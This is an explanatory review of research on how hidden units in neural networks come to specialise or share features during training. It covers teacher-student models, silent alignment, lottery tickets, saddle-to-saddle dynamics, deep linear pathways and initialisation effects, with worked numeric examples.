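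The formulas behind both results show why they differ. A small amount of specialisation Δ carries a penalty, because fewer weight settings are compatible with it. For many units and strong noise, the penalty per unit is about Δ²/2 with either activation function. The benefit from lower error is about αΔ³/(24π) for S-shaped units and αΔ²/(4π) for ReLU units. Because Δ³ shrinks faster than Δ², the penalty for S-shaped units exceeds the benefit when Δ is small enough, however much data there is. Only a large amount of specialisation gives a net benefit, and Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.75 at the transition. For ReLU units, the penalty and benefit both grow as Δ², so even the slightest specialisation gives a net benefit once α exceeds 2π, or about 6.3. S-shaped units need an α of 69.1 under the same conditions, about 11 times as much.

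Neither calculation shows that actual training reaches the dominant state. Biehl and colleagues checked theirs against simulations with 50 inputs and two or four units, and found qualitative agreement at moderate noise. Afanah and Rosenow say that their theory doesn't describe training trajectories. It also makes the simplifying assumption that all copies of the system in the calculation are equivalent, and they say they haven't tested the stability of this assumption. More generally, Gabrié and colleagues point out that effective training algorithms don't sample the possible solutions evenly.

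### Wide networks learn collectively first

A network with 1,000 units in each layer has a million student–teacher overlaps, so the equations of Saad and Solla no longer simplify the problem. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) therefore tracks the distribution of the overlaps. Its teacher and student both have k hidden units, k grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the student again trains on each example once.

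The activation function can be split into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and parts of higher degree. These parts are Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The student learns the linear part after on the order of k/η examples and the quadratic part after on the order of k²/η. Up to that point, the overlaps keep a Gaussian distribution and no student unit stands out as a match for any teacher unit.

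The student can learn these two parts without specialising because neither identifies individual units. The linear part of the teacher's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors. The quadratic part also allows many arrangements, as an identity for two numbers shows:

x_1² + x_2² = ((x_1 + x_2)/√2)² + ((x_1 − x_2)/√2)²

Suppose a teacher network has one unit for x_1 and one for x_2, while the student's two units compute (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and (x_1 − x_2)/√2. The squares of these values have the same sum in both networks, but the cubes generally do not. For x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, the cubes sum to 1 in the teacher and about 0.71 in the student. The student can therefore learn which directions belong to single teacher units only from terms of degree three or higher.

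This makes the lowest degree r, from three upwards, that is present in the activation function the decisive quantity. It is 3 for tanh and for ELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, and 4 for ReLU itself. (Tanh has no quadratic part, so its units go directly from the linear stage to specialisation.) Zhou and colleagues estimate that specialisation takes a number of examples of order

k^r / (log k)^{r−2}

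Let ω be the overlap between one student unit and the teacher unit it resembles most. On the narrow network's plateau, every student unit already had a sizeable overlap with every teacher unit, and small differences grew exponentially. In a wide network the individual overlaps are close to zero, and ω grows at a rate proportional to ω^{r−1}. For r = 3 the rate is proportional to ω², so the time ω takes to become large is proportional to 1/ω_0, where ω_0 is the starting overlap. Making ω_0 a hundred times smaller therefore makes this time a hundred times longer, instead of adding a fixed 230 units of time as in the earlier example.

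The logarithm appears because specialisation starts from the largest of each student unit's random overlaps with the k teacher units. A typical overlap is of order 1/√k, but the largest is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log k), which is 3.3 for 200 units.

The estimate also assumes that the learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so that noise from single-example updates doesn't wipe out the growing overlap. With a fixed learning rate and no noise, Zhou and colleagues obtain a lower power, k^{1+r/2}/(log k)^{(r−2)/2}. The table shows how much longer specialisation takes under each formula when the width doubles from 100 to 200 units.

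| Activation function | r | Fixed learning rate, noise ignored | Learning rate reduced with width |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, ELU | 3 | 5.3 times | 7.0 times |
| ReLU | 4 | 7.0 times | 12.1 times |

In their simulations, with up to 560 units and a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the time followed the noise-free formula. The slower law may therefore overestimate the time for networks of the sizes they tested, though it remains unclear why noise had so little effect.

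Zhou and colleagues' explanation is quadratic shielding. After the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, they no longer contribute to the average gradient, but they still add noise to each update. When this noise pushes the weights away from a correct linear or quadratic part, the fast learning of those parts pulls them back, so the disturbances don't accumulate over the much longer time that specialisation takes. If the pull is strong enough to hold the weights in place, the student tolerates a higher learning rate and specialises sooner by a constant factor, about 75 for ReLU, but the power of k stays the same.

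The calculation assumes that the weights stay where both parts are correct, which SGD does not guarantee at each step. Zhou and colleagues tested for shielding by measuring how far the overlaps drift on the plateau. As shielding predicts, the drift was proportional to ε² over short periods and to ε⁴ over long ones, where ε is the strength of the degree-r part. This is good evidence for shielding, but only in this model.

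The activation function also affects whether the student finds the right solution. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so units with exactly opposite weights have the same nonlinear part. In the simulations, ReLU students matched some teacher units with the wrong sign and, with output weights fixed at 1, got stuck at imperfect solutions. In Afanah and Rosenow's analysis, ReLU networks go through a smooth transition and approach zero error as data increase, but this describes the state that dominates in equilibrium, which gradient descent may not reach. Tanh and ELU units ended up with the correct signs, although pairs of tanh units sometimes pointed in opposite directions for a while and cancelled each other out.

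### Does specialisation survive more realistic inputs?

The inputs in all these models are lists of unrelated random numbers, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and the possible photographs fill only a small part of the space of all pixel values. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that the effective number of dimensions is about 14 for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072 numbers each.

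Goldt and colleagues built this feature into the hidden manifold model. The model draws D random numbers, the latent variables, which represent the few properties that vary between images. It mixes them into N weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to each sum to produce an input with N correlated, non-Gaussian entries. The teacher labels the example using the D latent variables, but the student receives only the N entries.

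The old method still works because of what Goldt and colleagues call Gaussian equivalence. The inputs are not Gaussian, but each student unit adds up many weakly correlated entries, so its weighted sum is nearly Gaussian as long as its weights don't line up too closely with the way the model generates the inputs. Overlaps still determine the error, though the equations are somewhat more complicated. R now measures the correlation between a student unit's weighted sum and a teacher unit's, because the student and teacher receive different inputs.

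With 10,000 inputs, 100 latent variables and two units in each network, all student–teacher overlaps were similar until about t = 10. After that, one student unit became strongly correlated with the first teacher unit and the other with the second, while the two student units became less alike. A single simulated training run closely followed the equations. The student's output weights were also trainable, so specialisation requires neither fixed output weights nor independent inputs.

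The test is a favourable one, however, because Gaussian equivalence means that, for a few units, the structured inputs act like Gaussian inputs with suitable correlations, and the labels still come from a teacher with separate units to find. Goldt and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, and found that these networks also learn functions of increasing complexity. That finding is about the function the whole network computes, and it doesn't show that individual units go through a plateau and then specialise.

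All these models also have only one hidden layer, and Zhou and colleagues leave deeper networks and teachers of a different width from the student to future work. They expect their timescales to depend on using each example only once, which is close to current practice for large language models but not for image classifiers. They cite work in which reusing examples let networks learn directions that are hard to find in a single pass. R can't be measured with real data because there is no teacher to compare the units with, and Zhou and colleagues describe finding signs of these stages without a known teacher as an open problem.

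## What decides which neuron takes which role?

In the teacher–student experiments, the initial weights and the competition between units decided which student unit matched which teacher unit. Researchers understand this process best when the initial weights are very small. The network's output is then close to zero, so the error on each example is roughly minus the correct answer and barely depends on what the units compute. As *Compressive Sensing* (2026) explains, the units therefore evolve almost independently at first. In this phase, called early alignment, their weight vectors rotate towards a few directions that depend on the data, while the weights are still small and the loss has hardly fallen.

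### Units rotate before they grow

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, worked out the timing for a linear network, in which φ(z) = z. They assumed whitened inputs, which means inputs rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction. Let p be the part of a unit's input weights that points in the direction the task requires, q the part at right angles to it, and a the output weight. With a learning rate of 1, the early equations are

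dp/dt = s · a,  da/dt = s · p,  dq/dt = 0

where s measures how strongly the inputs predict the answer. The values of p and a increase each other exponentially, while q stays where it was.

Suppose s = 1, p = a = 0.001 and q = 0.003, so the unit starts 72° away from the required direction. At t = 4, p has grown to 0.055 and the angle has shrunk to 3°. But the unit contributes only a · p = 0.003, or 0.3% of the correct answer, which lowers the loss by 0.6%. It doesn't supply half of the answer until about t = 6.9.

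In general, alignment takes a time of order 1/s, however small the weights are. The loss starts to fall at a time of order (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the initial weights. For s = 1, reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 delays the fall in loss from time 9.2 to time 18.4 but doesn't change the alignment time. Atanasov and colleagues call the effect silent alignment because it happens before the loss falls noticeably.

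They also found the effect in a ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. Alignment was complete by about t = 50, and the loss began to fall at about t = 300. They measured the tangent kernel, which records how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel describes what the whole network has become sensitive to, so it doesn't identify the role of any single unit. The effect was weaker without whitening, because the kernel then keeps changing direction while the loss falls.

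*Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) proves that individual ReLU units end up close to a few "extremal vectors" if the initial weights are small enough. Most analyses that follow training to the end find only one or two of these vectors, but nobody has a general rule for their number. Some units instead become inactive on every training example, so their gradient is zero and they never change again.

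The resulting clustering of weight vectors around a few isolated directions is called condensation. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a condensed network is equivalent to a smaller one. For example, if w_2 = 3w_1, two ReLU units contribute (a_1 + 3a_2) φ(w_1·x), which a single unit could also contribute.

Weight decay can make a network condense even when its initial weights are large. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), such a network trained with weight decay fitted four data points within a few hundred updates and condensed much later. Without weight decay, it fitted the points just as readily but did not condense. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes an example in which condensing early harms the final convergence.

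### A race between units

Alignment doesn't explain why some of the units that turn towards the same direction become large while others stay small. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) addresses this question for a ReLU network with one hidden layer that sorts examples into two classes.

A ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it, which form its effective dataset. In her account, the unit's output weights come to favour whichever class activates it more. If that is class 1, its input weights turn early in training toward the sum of the class 1 examples minus the sum of the class 2 examples, both taken over its effective dataset.

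Suppose class 1 consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 2 of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A unit with input weights proportional to (3, 1) responds to (1, 1) and, less strongly, to (1, −1). It therefore comes to favour class 1, and its target is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). The unit turns towards this target until it reaches the direction of (1, 1). If it turned further, (−1, 1) would replace (1, −1) in its effective dataset, which would change the target to (2, 0) and turn the unit back. So it settles on (1, 1), the example it was closest to at the start.

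Pinson's second principle, "unlocking", is that a unit's growth depends on how close it is to its target. Let n be the length of the unit's input weight vector times the length of its output weight vector, and let δ be the angle between the input weights and the target. Then

dn/dt = c · cos(δ) · n

The factor c depends on the learning rate and on the size and number of the examples the unit learns from. A unit at right angles to its target rotates without growing, and growth is fastest when δ is zero. Rotation and growth therefore overlap, whereas in a strict version of silent alignment all the rotation would happen before any growth.

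The third principle is "racing". Units with the same target have the same c, which shrinks as the errors on their examples shrink. The units that grow first remove most of the error, which slows the growth of the others in the group.

If two units, A and B, start at 20° and 80° from a shared target, A initially grows more than five times as fast, because cos 20° is 0.94 and cos 80° is 0.17. If the angles stayed fixed, B would grow less than fourfold in the time A took to grow a thousandfold. Pinson uses a similar calculation to argue that even a slight advantage grows exponentially.

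That overstates the effect, because B also keeps rotating and soon grows as fast as A. If the effective dataset is fixed and each unit's input and output weights start with the same small length, solving the equations with rotation included gives A about 73% of the combined contribution and B about 27%. A keeps its early lead, but the ratio between them stops growing. Initial size matters too. Doubling all of A's starting weights would quadruple the ratio of its final size to B's.

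### How well does the starting angle predict the outcome?

Pinson's first experiment used a version of the four-point problem with a cluster of examples around each point, each cluster at a different distance from the origin. The loss fell in four separate drops. Four groups of units aligned at different speeds, and each group finished just before one of the drops. Examples with larger values produce a larger c, so the data determined the order in which the network solved the parts of the task. A unit's initial direction determined which part it learned.

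Her second experiment used greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and a network with 250 hidden units. One class consisted of aeroplanes and cats, the other of cars and birds. With 200 images and very small initial weights, training began with a long plateau. A unit's angle to its target at initialisation largely predicted its final size. The angle after 500 training steps, shortly before the loss fell, predicted very well which units would be largest. After training, merging units that pointed in almost the same direction reduced the 250 units to 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

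With initial weights of a more usual size, the plateau disappeared and merging units was no longer harmless, but the early angles still correlated strongly with the final sizes. With 2,000 images, the differences in growth were even less clear, though the angles remained predictive. Pinson's main text shows these relationships in scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how much less accurate the predictions become from one setting to the next.

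She gives several reasons why the prediction can't be exact. At initialisation, nobody knows how a unit's effective dataset will change during its first steps. Some groups also start their race much later than others, so a unit that looks unimportant may belong to a slow group. And once the loss falls, target directions can move, which may give a badly placed unit a second chance. The prediction therefore improves until the unit's own group starts to reduce the loss, and may become less reliable after that.

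### Winning tickets

This race could explain a well-known result about pruning, the removal of weights from a network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin trained networks, removed the weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained them again. The resulting smaller networks, which they called winning tickets, reached test accuracy comparable to that of the originals in a comparable number of training steps. According to Pinson, a ticket has to start from its original initial values to perform this well, which suggests that its pattern of connections alone isn't enough.

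The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains such a subnetwork before training begins. The lottery ticket conjecture is the separate claim that gradient descent on the full network finds a lucky subnetwork and amplifies it. The hypothesis could be true and the conjecture false if training used the full network in some other way and the subnetwork also happened to be trainable.

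Evidence for the hypothesis is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) recounts an extreme case in which a large image classifier with random weights contained a subnetwork that, without any training of its weights, matched a smaller trained classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. There is also a proof that a sufficiently large random network contains an approximation to any given target network. These results show that large random networks can contain good subnetworks, but not whether gradient descent selects them.

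Pinson adds to the conjecture by proposing that a unit is lucky if its direction starts close to one the task needs, and by describing how training then gives it larger weights that survive pruning. But her theory is about whole units, while Frankle and Carbin's procedure removes individual weights. The theory can therefore explain why most weights of a small unit are pruned, but not which weights of a large unit remain.

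Several findings about tickets fit Pinson's account. She cites work in which the signs of the initial weights mattered more than their exact values, and *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) argues that the signs are all a ticket needs. This makes sense if direction is decisive, because replacing every entry of a long random Gaussian vector with its sign turns it by only about 37°, while an unrelated random vector would be about 90° away. Pinson also cites evidence that a ticket found on one dataset works on similar datasets, which presumably require similar directions.

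Other results suggest that it may be better to follow the pattern of weights that represents each feature than to follow individual units or weights. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studied these patterns in small networks that learn logical clauses. Winning tickets corresponded to patterns that were already close to their final form at initialisation. But some patterns that also started close did not survive training, mostly in units where too many features competed. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a set of compatible patterns, and that which subnetwork it is matters less.

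How early winners can be recognised is also uncertain. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) examined a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to split a model's activity into many separate features. Ranking the features after 5% of training helped to predict which would be clearest at the end, but the features kept changing after that point. Because a sparse autoencoder is an analysis tool, the result may not apply to a network's own units. Lottery ticket studies are also hard to compare because the field has no agreed experimental setting, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

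### From one saddle point to the next

The four drops in Pinson's first experiment are an example of saddle-to-saddle learning. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction away from it. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows how such points arise from smaller networks. If a network with one hidden unit has reached its best solution, a wider network can reproduce that solution by setting the extra units to zero or making them copies of the first. The wider network's gradient is then also zero, but it could usually reach a lower loss with more units in use.

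Training from small weights can therefore pass close to the best one-unit solution, stay there for a while, and then move on to a two-unit solution. The loss curve looks like a staircase, and at each drop the network starts using one or a few more units.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe which unit comes into use next. They divide the units into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero. A dormant unit's utility U measures how well its output, with the weights rescaled to length 1, matches the part of the answer that the active units leave unexplained. If U were constant, a linear or ReLU unit whose weights start with length r would become active after a time

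t = ln(1/r) / (2ηU)

With a learning rate η of 1 and r = 0.001, a unit with U = 0.5 needs 6.9 time units and a unit with U = 0.25 needs 13.8. To catch up, the second unit would have to start about 32 times larger. As with the starting difference on the plateau, the initial size enters only through a logarithm, so being useful matters much more than being large. (In reality U increases as the unit rotates, so Kunin and colleagues add it up over time.)

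After each drop, the active units account for more of the answer, which changes the remaining units' utilities. A direction that was useful before the drop may now be useless if another unit has already learned it. A late unit's role therefore depends on both its initial weights and what the network has already learned.

Initial size matters more for other kinds of unit, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. In linear networks, the strongest correlation in the data grows fastest in every unit at once. The whole layer lines up with it, and the step has no individual winner. In networks whose units depend on the square of their input weights, one unit wins each step because it started larger. The simplest equation for this is dv/dt = v², which has the solution

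v(t) = 1 / (1/v_0 − t)

Two units that start at 0.010 and 0.009 differ by about 11%. When the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second is only at 0.083, about a twelfth as large. Under exponential growth, the difference would still be about 11%.

Zhang and colleagues used simulations to distinguish the two mechanisms. Adding units should shorten the delay only if initial differences between units cause it, because with more units, several are more likely to start near the top. Adding units shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in language models, but hardly affected linear networks. Making all the correlations in the data equally strong removed the intermediate plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in self-attention.

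Not every network learns this way. Networks with large random initial weights generally don't, and tanh networks align early but probably don't then follow a sequence of saddles. The optimiser matters too. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), spectral gradient descent, an idealised relative of the recent optimiser Muon, avoids these saddle points in linear networks and doesn't learn the solution one part at a time.

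The theory for deep networks mainly covers the beginning of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best direction for leaving the first saddle point has nearly one-dimensional weights in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the strongest component is at least ℓ^{1/4} times as large as any other, which is a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

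### How much is fixed at initialisation?

The strongest case for roles being fixed from the start comes from modular addition, the task of adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU units on this task with p = 23. After training, each unit's weights formed a wave with a single frequency, and the units divided into groups covering all 11 possible frequencies.

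A unit's random initial weights are a mixture of all these frequencies, which then compete within the unit. For each frequency, He and colleagues define the mismatch D = 2φ − ψ, where φ and ψ are the phases (horizontal shifts) of the waves in the input and output weights, respectively. The value of cos D governs how fast the wave grows, and sin D governs how fast D shrinks towards zero. The frequency that wins usually starts with a large wave and a small mismatch. He and colleagues prove this for small initial weights and units that square their weighted sum, and in that setting they regard a unit's final frequency as entirely determined by its initial weights.

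Their trained units also ended with nearly equal sizes. The initial draw determined each unit's role but, unlike in Pinson's race, didn't make some units much more important than others. How much a lucky start affects a unit's importance therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on whether there are enough separate roles for all the units.

Evidence from ordinary training is less specific. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020) reports that well-trained networks kept recognisable traces of their initial weights and never ended far from them. But even when weights stay close to their starting values, those values may not predict what each unit will do. Larger initial weights also move a network towards lazy training, in which the units' features hardly change and each unit keeps much of its original direction. In Pinson's experiments,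 increasing the scale of the initial weights visibly reduced alignment.

When the initial weights are small, the data largely determine which directions the network can learn and in what order, and the random initial values largely determine which unit takes which direction. This matching of units to directions is more accidental than the lottery metaphor suggests. ConstNet's units started out identical, so none had a lucky starting position, but with a little dropout the network still reached normal accuracy. Any roles its units took must therefore have been decided during training.

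## When do neurons divide the work, and when do they share it?

When several units turn towards the same direction, one may end up supplying almost the whole feature, or each may supply part of it. Theorists study the difference in linear networks, where φ(z) = z, because they can solve the training equations. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that even these networks go through long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error.

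We can think of the network as a set of parallel pathways from input to output. The simplest pathway is a single hidden unit with its input weights and its output weight. A deeper pathway is a chain of several layers. The network adds up the pathways' outputs, so all the pathways train on the same error.

### Two pathways and one feature

Suppose the network should pass on one feature with strength 1, and let s_1 and s_2 be the strengths with which two pathways pass it on. The remaining error is 1 − s_1 − s_2. In a two-layer pathway, s is the product of two weights. If the two weights are equal, each is √s, and each grows at a rate of √s times the error (with a learning rate of 1). The strength therefore follows

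ds_i/dt = 2s_i (1 − s_1 − s_2)

Both pathways grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them never changes. If they start at 0.02 and 0.01, they end at 0.67 and 0.33.

In a three-layer pathway with equal weights, each weight is s^{1/3} and grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two weights times the error. This gives

ds_i/dt = 3s_i^{4/3} (1 − s_1 − s_2)

Now the stronger pathway also grows by a larger percentage. Its percentage growth is 26% faster at the start, and the advantage increases as the ratio widens. The same starting values end near 0.88 and 0.12. For L layers the exponent is 2 − 2/L, and solving the equations for other depths gives these results:

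| Layers of weights | Final strengths from 0.02 and 0.01 | Final strengths from 0.0002 and 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.994 and 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.999 and 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.97 and 0.03 | over 0.999 and under 0.001 |

Greater depth tends to let one pathway dominate, because the gradient for each weight contains the product of all the other weights in its pathway. That product contains one weight in a two-layer pathway but six in a seven-layer one, so having slightly larger weights gives a pathway a greater advantage in a deeper network. With more than two layers, smaller starting weights also make the outcome more extreme, because the ratio between the pathways' weights has longer to grow before the error disappears.

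Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, derived this effect for wide networks with random weights. They also trained two-pathway networks with 1,000 units per layer on a task with eight features. With two layers of weights, the pathways shared the features roughly evenly. With three or four layers, the split was uneven, and with seven, each of the strongest features was concentrated in one pathway. ReLU and tanh networks showed the same trend.

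The pathway that learned a given feature varied with the random initialisation. In the limit of infinitely many units, the pathways start out exactly equal, and Shi and colleagues find that they share every feature evenly at any depth. A disturbance during training can also create the difference needed for pathways to specialise. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), an early deficit in one pathway let the other learn more of the feature, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

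Pathways divide the work only if different features are concentrated in different pathways, and Shi and colleagues caution that this need not happen. Every feature could end up in the same pathway. If eight features each went to either of two pathways independently and with equal odds, all eight would end up in the same one in 1 of 128 runs on average.

### Large learning rates can restore sharing

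The equations above assume infinitely small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that large steps can reverse the outcome. Gradient descent with learning rate η can only settle where the largest curvature of the loss is below 2/η. For pathways with L layers of equal weights, that curvature is

L · Σ s_i^{2−2/L}

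With two three-layer pathways, the curvature of the loss is 3 if one pathway supplies the whole feature, 2.70 if they split it 0.88 to 0.12, and 2.38 if they split it evenly. At a learning rate of 0.1, training is stable at curvatures up to 20, so all three solutions are stable and the stronger pathway keeps its larger share. At a learning rate of 0.8 the limit is 2.5, and only splits more even than about 0.73 to 0.27 are stable. With two-layer pathways the curvature is 2 for every split, so large steps don't favour any particular split.

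In Kim and Lee's simulations, one pathway first became dominant, as the small-step equations predict. The curvature then exceeded the limit of 2/η, and the error began to oscillate between positive and negative. These oscillations gradually moved strength from the dominant pathway to the other until the curvature had fallen to 2/η. A small tanh network with two three-layer pathways behaved the same way.

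Large steps also counteracted differences in depth. With small steps, a shallow pathway learns faster than a parallel deep one and takes over the feature, but with large steps the deeper pathway recovered part of it. Steps that are too large can flip the sign of the dominant pathway and end the rebalancing.

Ordinary training often pushes the curvature up to about 2/η, so the effect may matter outside these models. The evidence so far comes from linear networks and one small nonlinear network, and Kim and Lee leave modular architectures to future work.

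### Unequal input and output weights

Two-layer pathways can also produce a winner if their two layers start out unequal. Let a be a unit's output weight and |w| the length of its input weight vector, and suppose that w already points in the direction of the feature. The imbalance is

λ = a² − |w|²

Training doesn't change λ. The output weight grows at a rate of |w| times the error, and |w| grows at a rate of a times the error, so a² and |w|² always grow by the same amount. The strength s = a|w| grows at a rate of (a² + |w|²) times the error. Since (a² + |w|²)² = (a² − |w|²)² + 4a²|w|², this is

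ds/dt = √(λ² + 4s²) × the remaining error

When λ = 0, this is the earlier equation for balanced pathways, which grow slowly while s is small. An imbalanced pathway grows quickly from the start. Suppose pathway A starts with a = 1 and |w| = 0.01, and pathway B starts with a = |w| = 0.1. Both have a starting strength of 0.01, but A initially grows 50 times as fast, and ends with a strength of 0.96 while B ends with 0.04.

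Each pathway's final strength depends on its imbalance, λ, relative to the other pathway's. If both start with almost no strength, their final strengths are proportional to their values of λ, so values of 1 and 0.5 lead to final strengths of 0.67 and 0.33.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, mapped whether a network specialises for many pairs of imbalances. They count a network as specialised if the faster pathway finishes learning before the slower one begins. In their phase diagram, raising the faster pathway's imbalance moves a network from the unspecialised region to the specialised one, and raising the slower pathway's imbalance has the opposite effect.

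They describe the boundary as a clear phase transition, but the final strengths in the equation above change smoothly with λ. How sharp the boundary is therefore depends partly on the threshold at which they consider a pathway to have begun learning.

Jarvis and colleagues tested the idea in a more realistic network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the images from them. They trained it on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. They multiplied the usual initial weights of the encoder's first layers by a gain g and those of its last layer by 1/g. When g was small, so that the last layer had relatively large weights, individual numbers in the list corresponded more closely to single properties of the scene, and the quality of the reconstructions hardly changed. They ran each setting only four times and call the results preliminary.

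A second experiment used a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 hidden units. Without any penalty on activity, starting with larger output weights made each unit respond to fewer images. With the usual penalty, the initial imbalance made no difference, so explicit pressure towards sparse activity can outweigh the effect of initialisation.

### Rich and lazy training

The equation for ds/dt gives the same speed for λ = −1 as for λ = 1, but in practice large input weights and large output weights have different effects. The equation assumes that w already points towards the feature. A short random w turns towards the feature easily, but a long one barely turns, and the network then fits the data mostly by adjusting its output weights. Jarvis and colleagues cite work in which large input weights led to lazy training and large output weights led to rich training.

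Large initial weights in both layers also favour lazy training, in which the hidden features hardly change and the network learns by recombining them. In rich training, the features change substantially.

Suppose a network has two linear units, each with one input weight and one output weight. All four weights start at size c, but unit 2's output weight is negative, so the two units' contributions cancel. The target strength is again 1. During training, unit 1's weights grow and unit 2's shrink, while the size of unit 1's weights multiplied by the size of unit 2's stays at c².

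| Initial size c | Final weight size, unit 1 | Final weight size, unit 2 | Contributions to the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.025 | 9.975 | 100.5 and −99.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.0001 and −0.0001 |

If the weights start large, changing them by 0.25% is enough to fit the task, and the network still depends on both units. If they start small, unit 1 has to grow tenfold and ends up supplying essentially all of the output.

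Rich training doesn't always make one pathway learn a feature alone. The balanced two-layer pathways that started at 0.02 and 0.01 shared the feature, even though their strengths grew about 33-fold, which means they trained richly. Jarvis and colleagues analyse only the rich regime, so the imbalances they study have an effect on specialisation beyond that of whether training is rich or lazy.

### Does the activation function decide?

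Earlier results suggested that whether neurons divide the work or share it depends mainly on the activation function. In one experiment in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained a student network with five hidden units to match the outputs of a teacher network with two, keeping the output weights fixed at 1. With sigmoidal units, two student units each matched one teacher unit, while the other three carried no information about the teacher. With ReLU units, all five overlapped with the teacher's units.

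Goldt and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily several units can reproduce the output of one. Two ReLU units, each with half the input weights of a third, together produce the same output as the third, because φ(z/2) + φ(z/2) = φ(z). With the S-shaped function they used, two half-strength units give a total of 1.37 at z = 2, while a single full-strength unit gives 0.95.

When Goldt and colleagues also trained the output weights, a sigmoidal student with five units now used all of them, two for one teacher unit and three for the other. The output weights in each group added up to roughly the teacher's output weight, so the student averaged several estimates of the same teacher unit. This averaging reduced the effect of noise in the labels, and larger students ended with lower error. Larger ReLU students did not have this advantage, and Goldt and colleagues suggest this may be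 because their units did not specialise.

Jarvis and colleagues reply that initialisation is chiefly responsible. With suitable starting weights, they trained a ReLU student that specialised and a sigmoidal student that didn't. They then varied the initial weights systematically for one teacher unit and two student units, and measured specialisation by the entropy

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is unit i's share of the total, for example of the output weights. Two equal shares give 0.69, the maximum for two units, and shares of 0.96 and 0.04 give 0.17. For both activation functions, the strongest influence on H was how unequal the two output weights were at the start. The scale of the weights also mattered.

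The setup of the 2019 experiments supports this reply, because Goldt and colleagues changed the initial scale together with the activation function. They drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 1 for the sigmoidal students and about 0.19 (for 784 inputs) for the ReLU students.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Goldt and colleagues call the five-unit sigmoidal student specialised because each of its units matches one teacher unit. By the entropy measure it would count as largely unspecialised, because all five units are in use. In Jarvis and colleagues' most unequal initialisation, one of the two units starts with an output weight of zero, so much of the asymmetry is there before training. Their counterexamples show that the activation function alone doesn't decide the outcome, but they don't show how often ordinary random initialisation overrides its effect.

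### What happens when a second task follows

Whether units share a feature can affect what happens when the network learns another task, even if it doesn't affect the error on the current one. Networks often lose an old ability while learning a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Jarvis and colleagues trained a student on one teacher, then gave it a new set of output weights and trained it on a second teacher. They controlled how similar the two teachers were.

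If the student had specialised on the first task, forgetting was greatest when the second task was moderately similar. Some of the same researchers had helped explain this in earlier work. The student has an idle unit, and training on a very different task activates that unit and leaves the old one mostly unchanged. A nearly identical task requires little change to the old unit. For a moderately similar task, training reuses the old unit and changes it enough to damage performance on the first task. The researchers call this pattern Maslow's hammer, after the saying that everything looks like a nail to someone with only a hammer.

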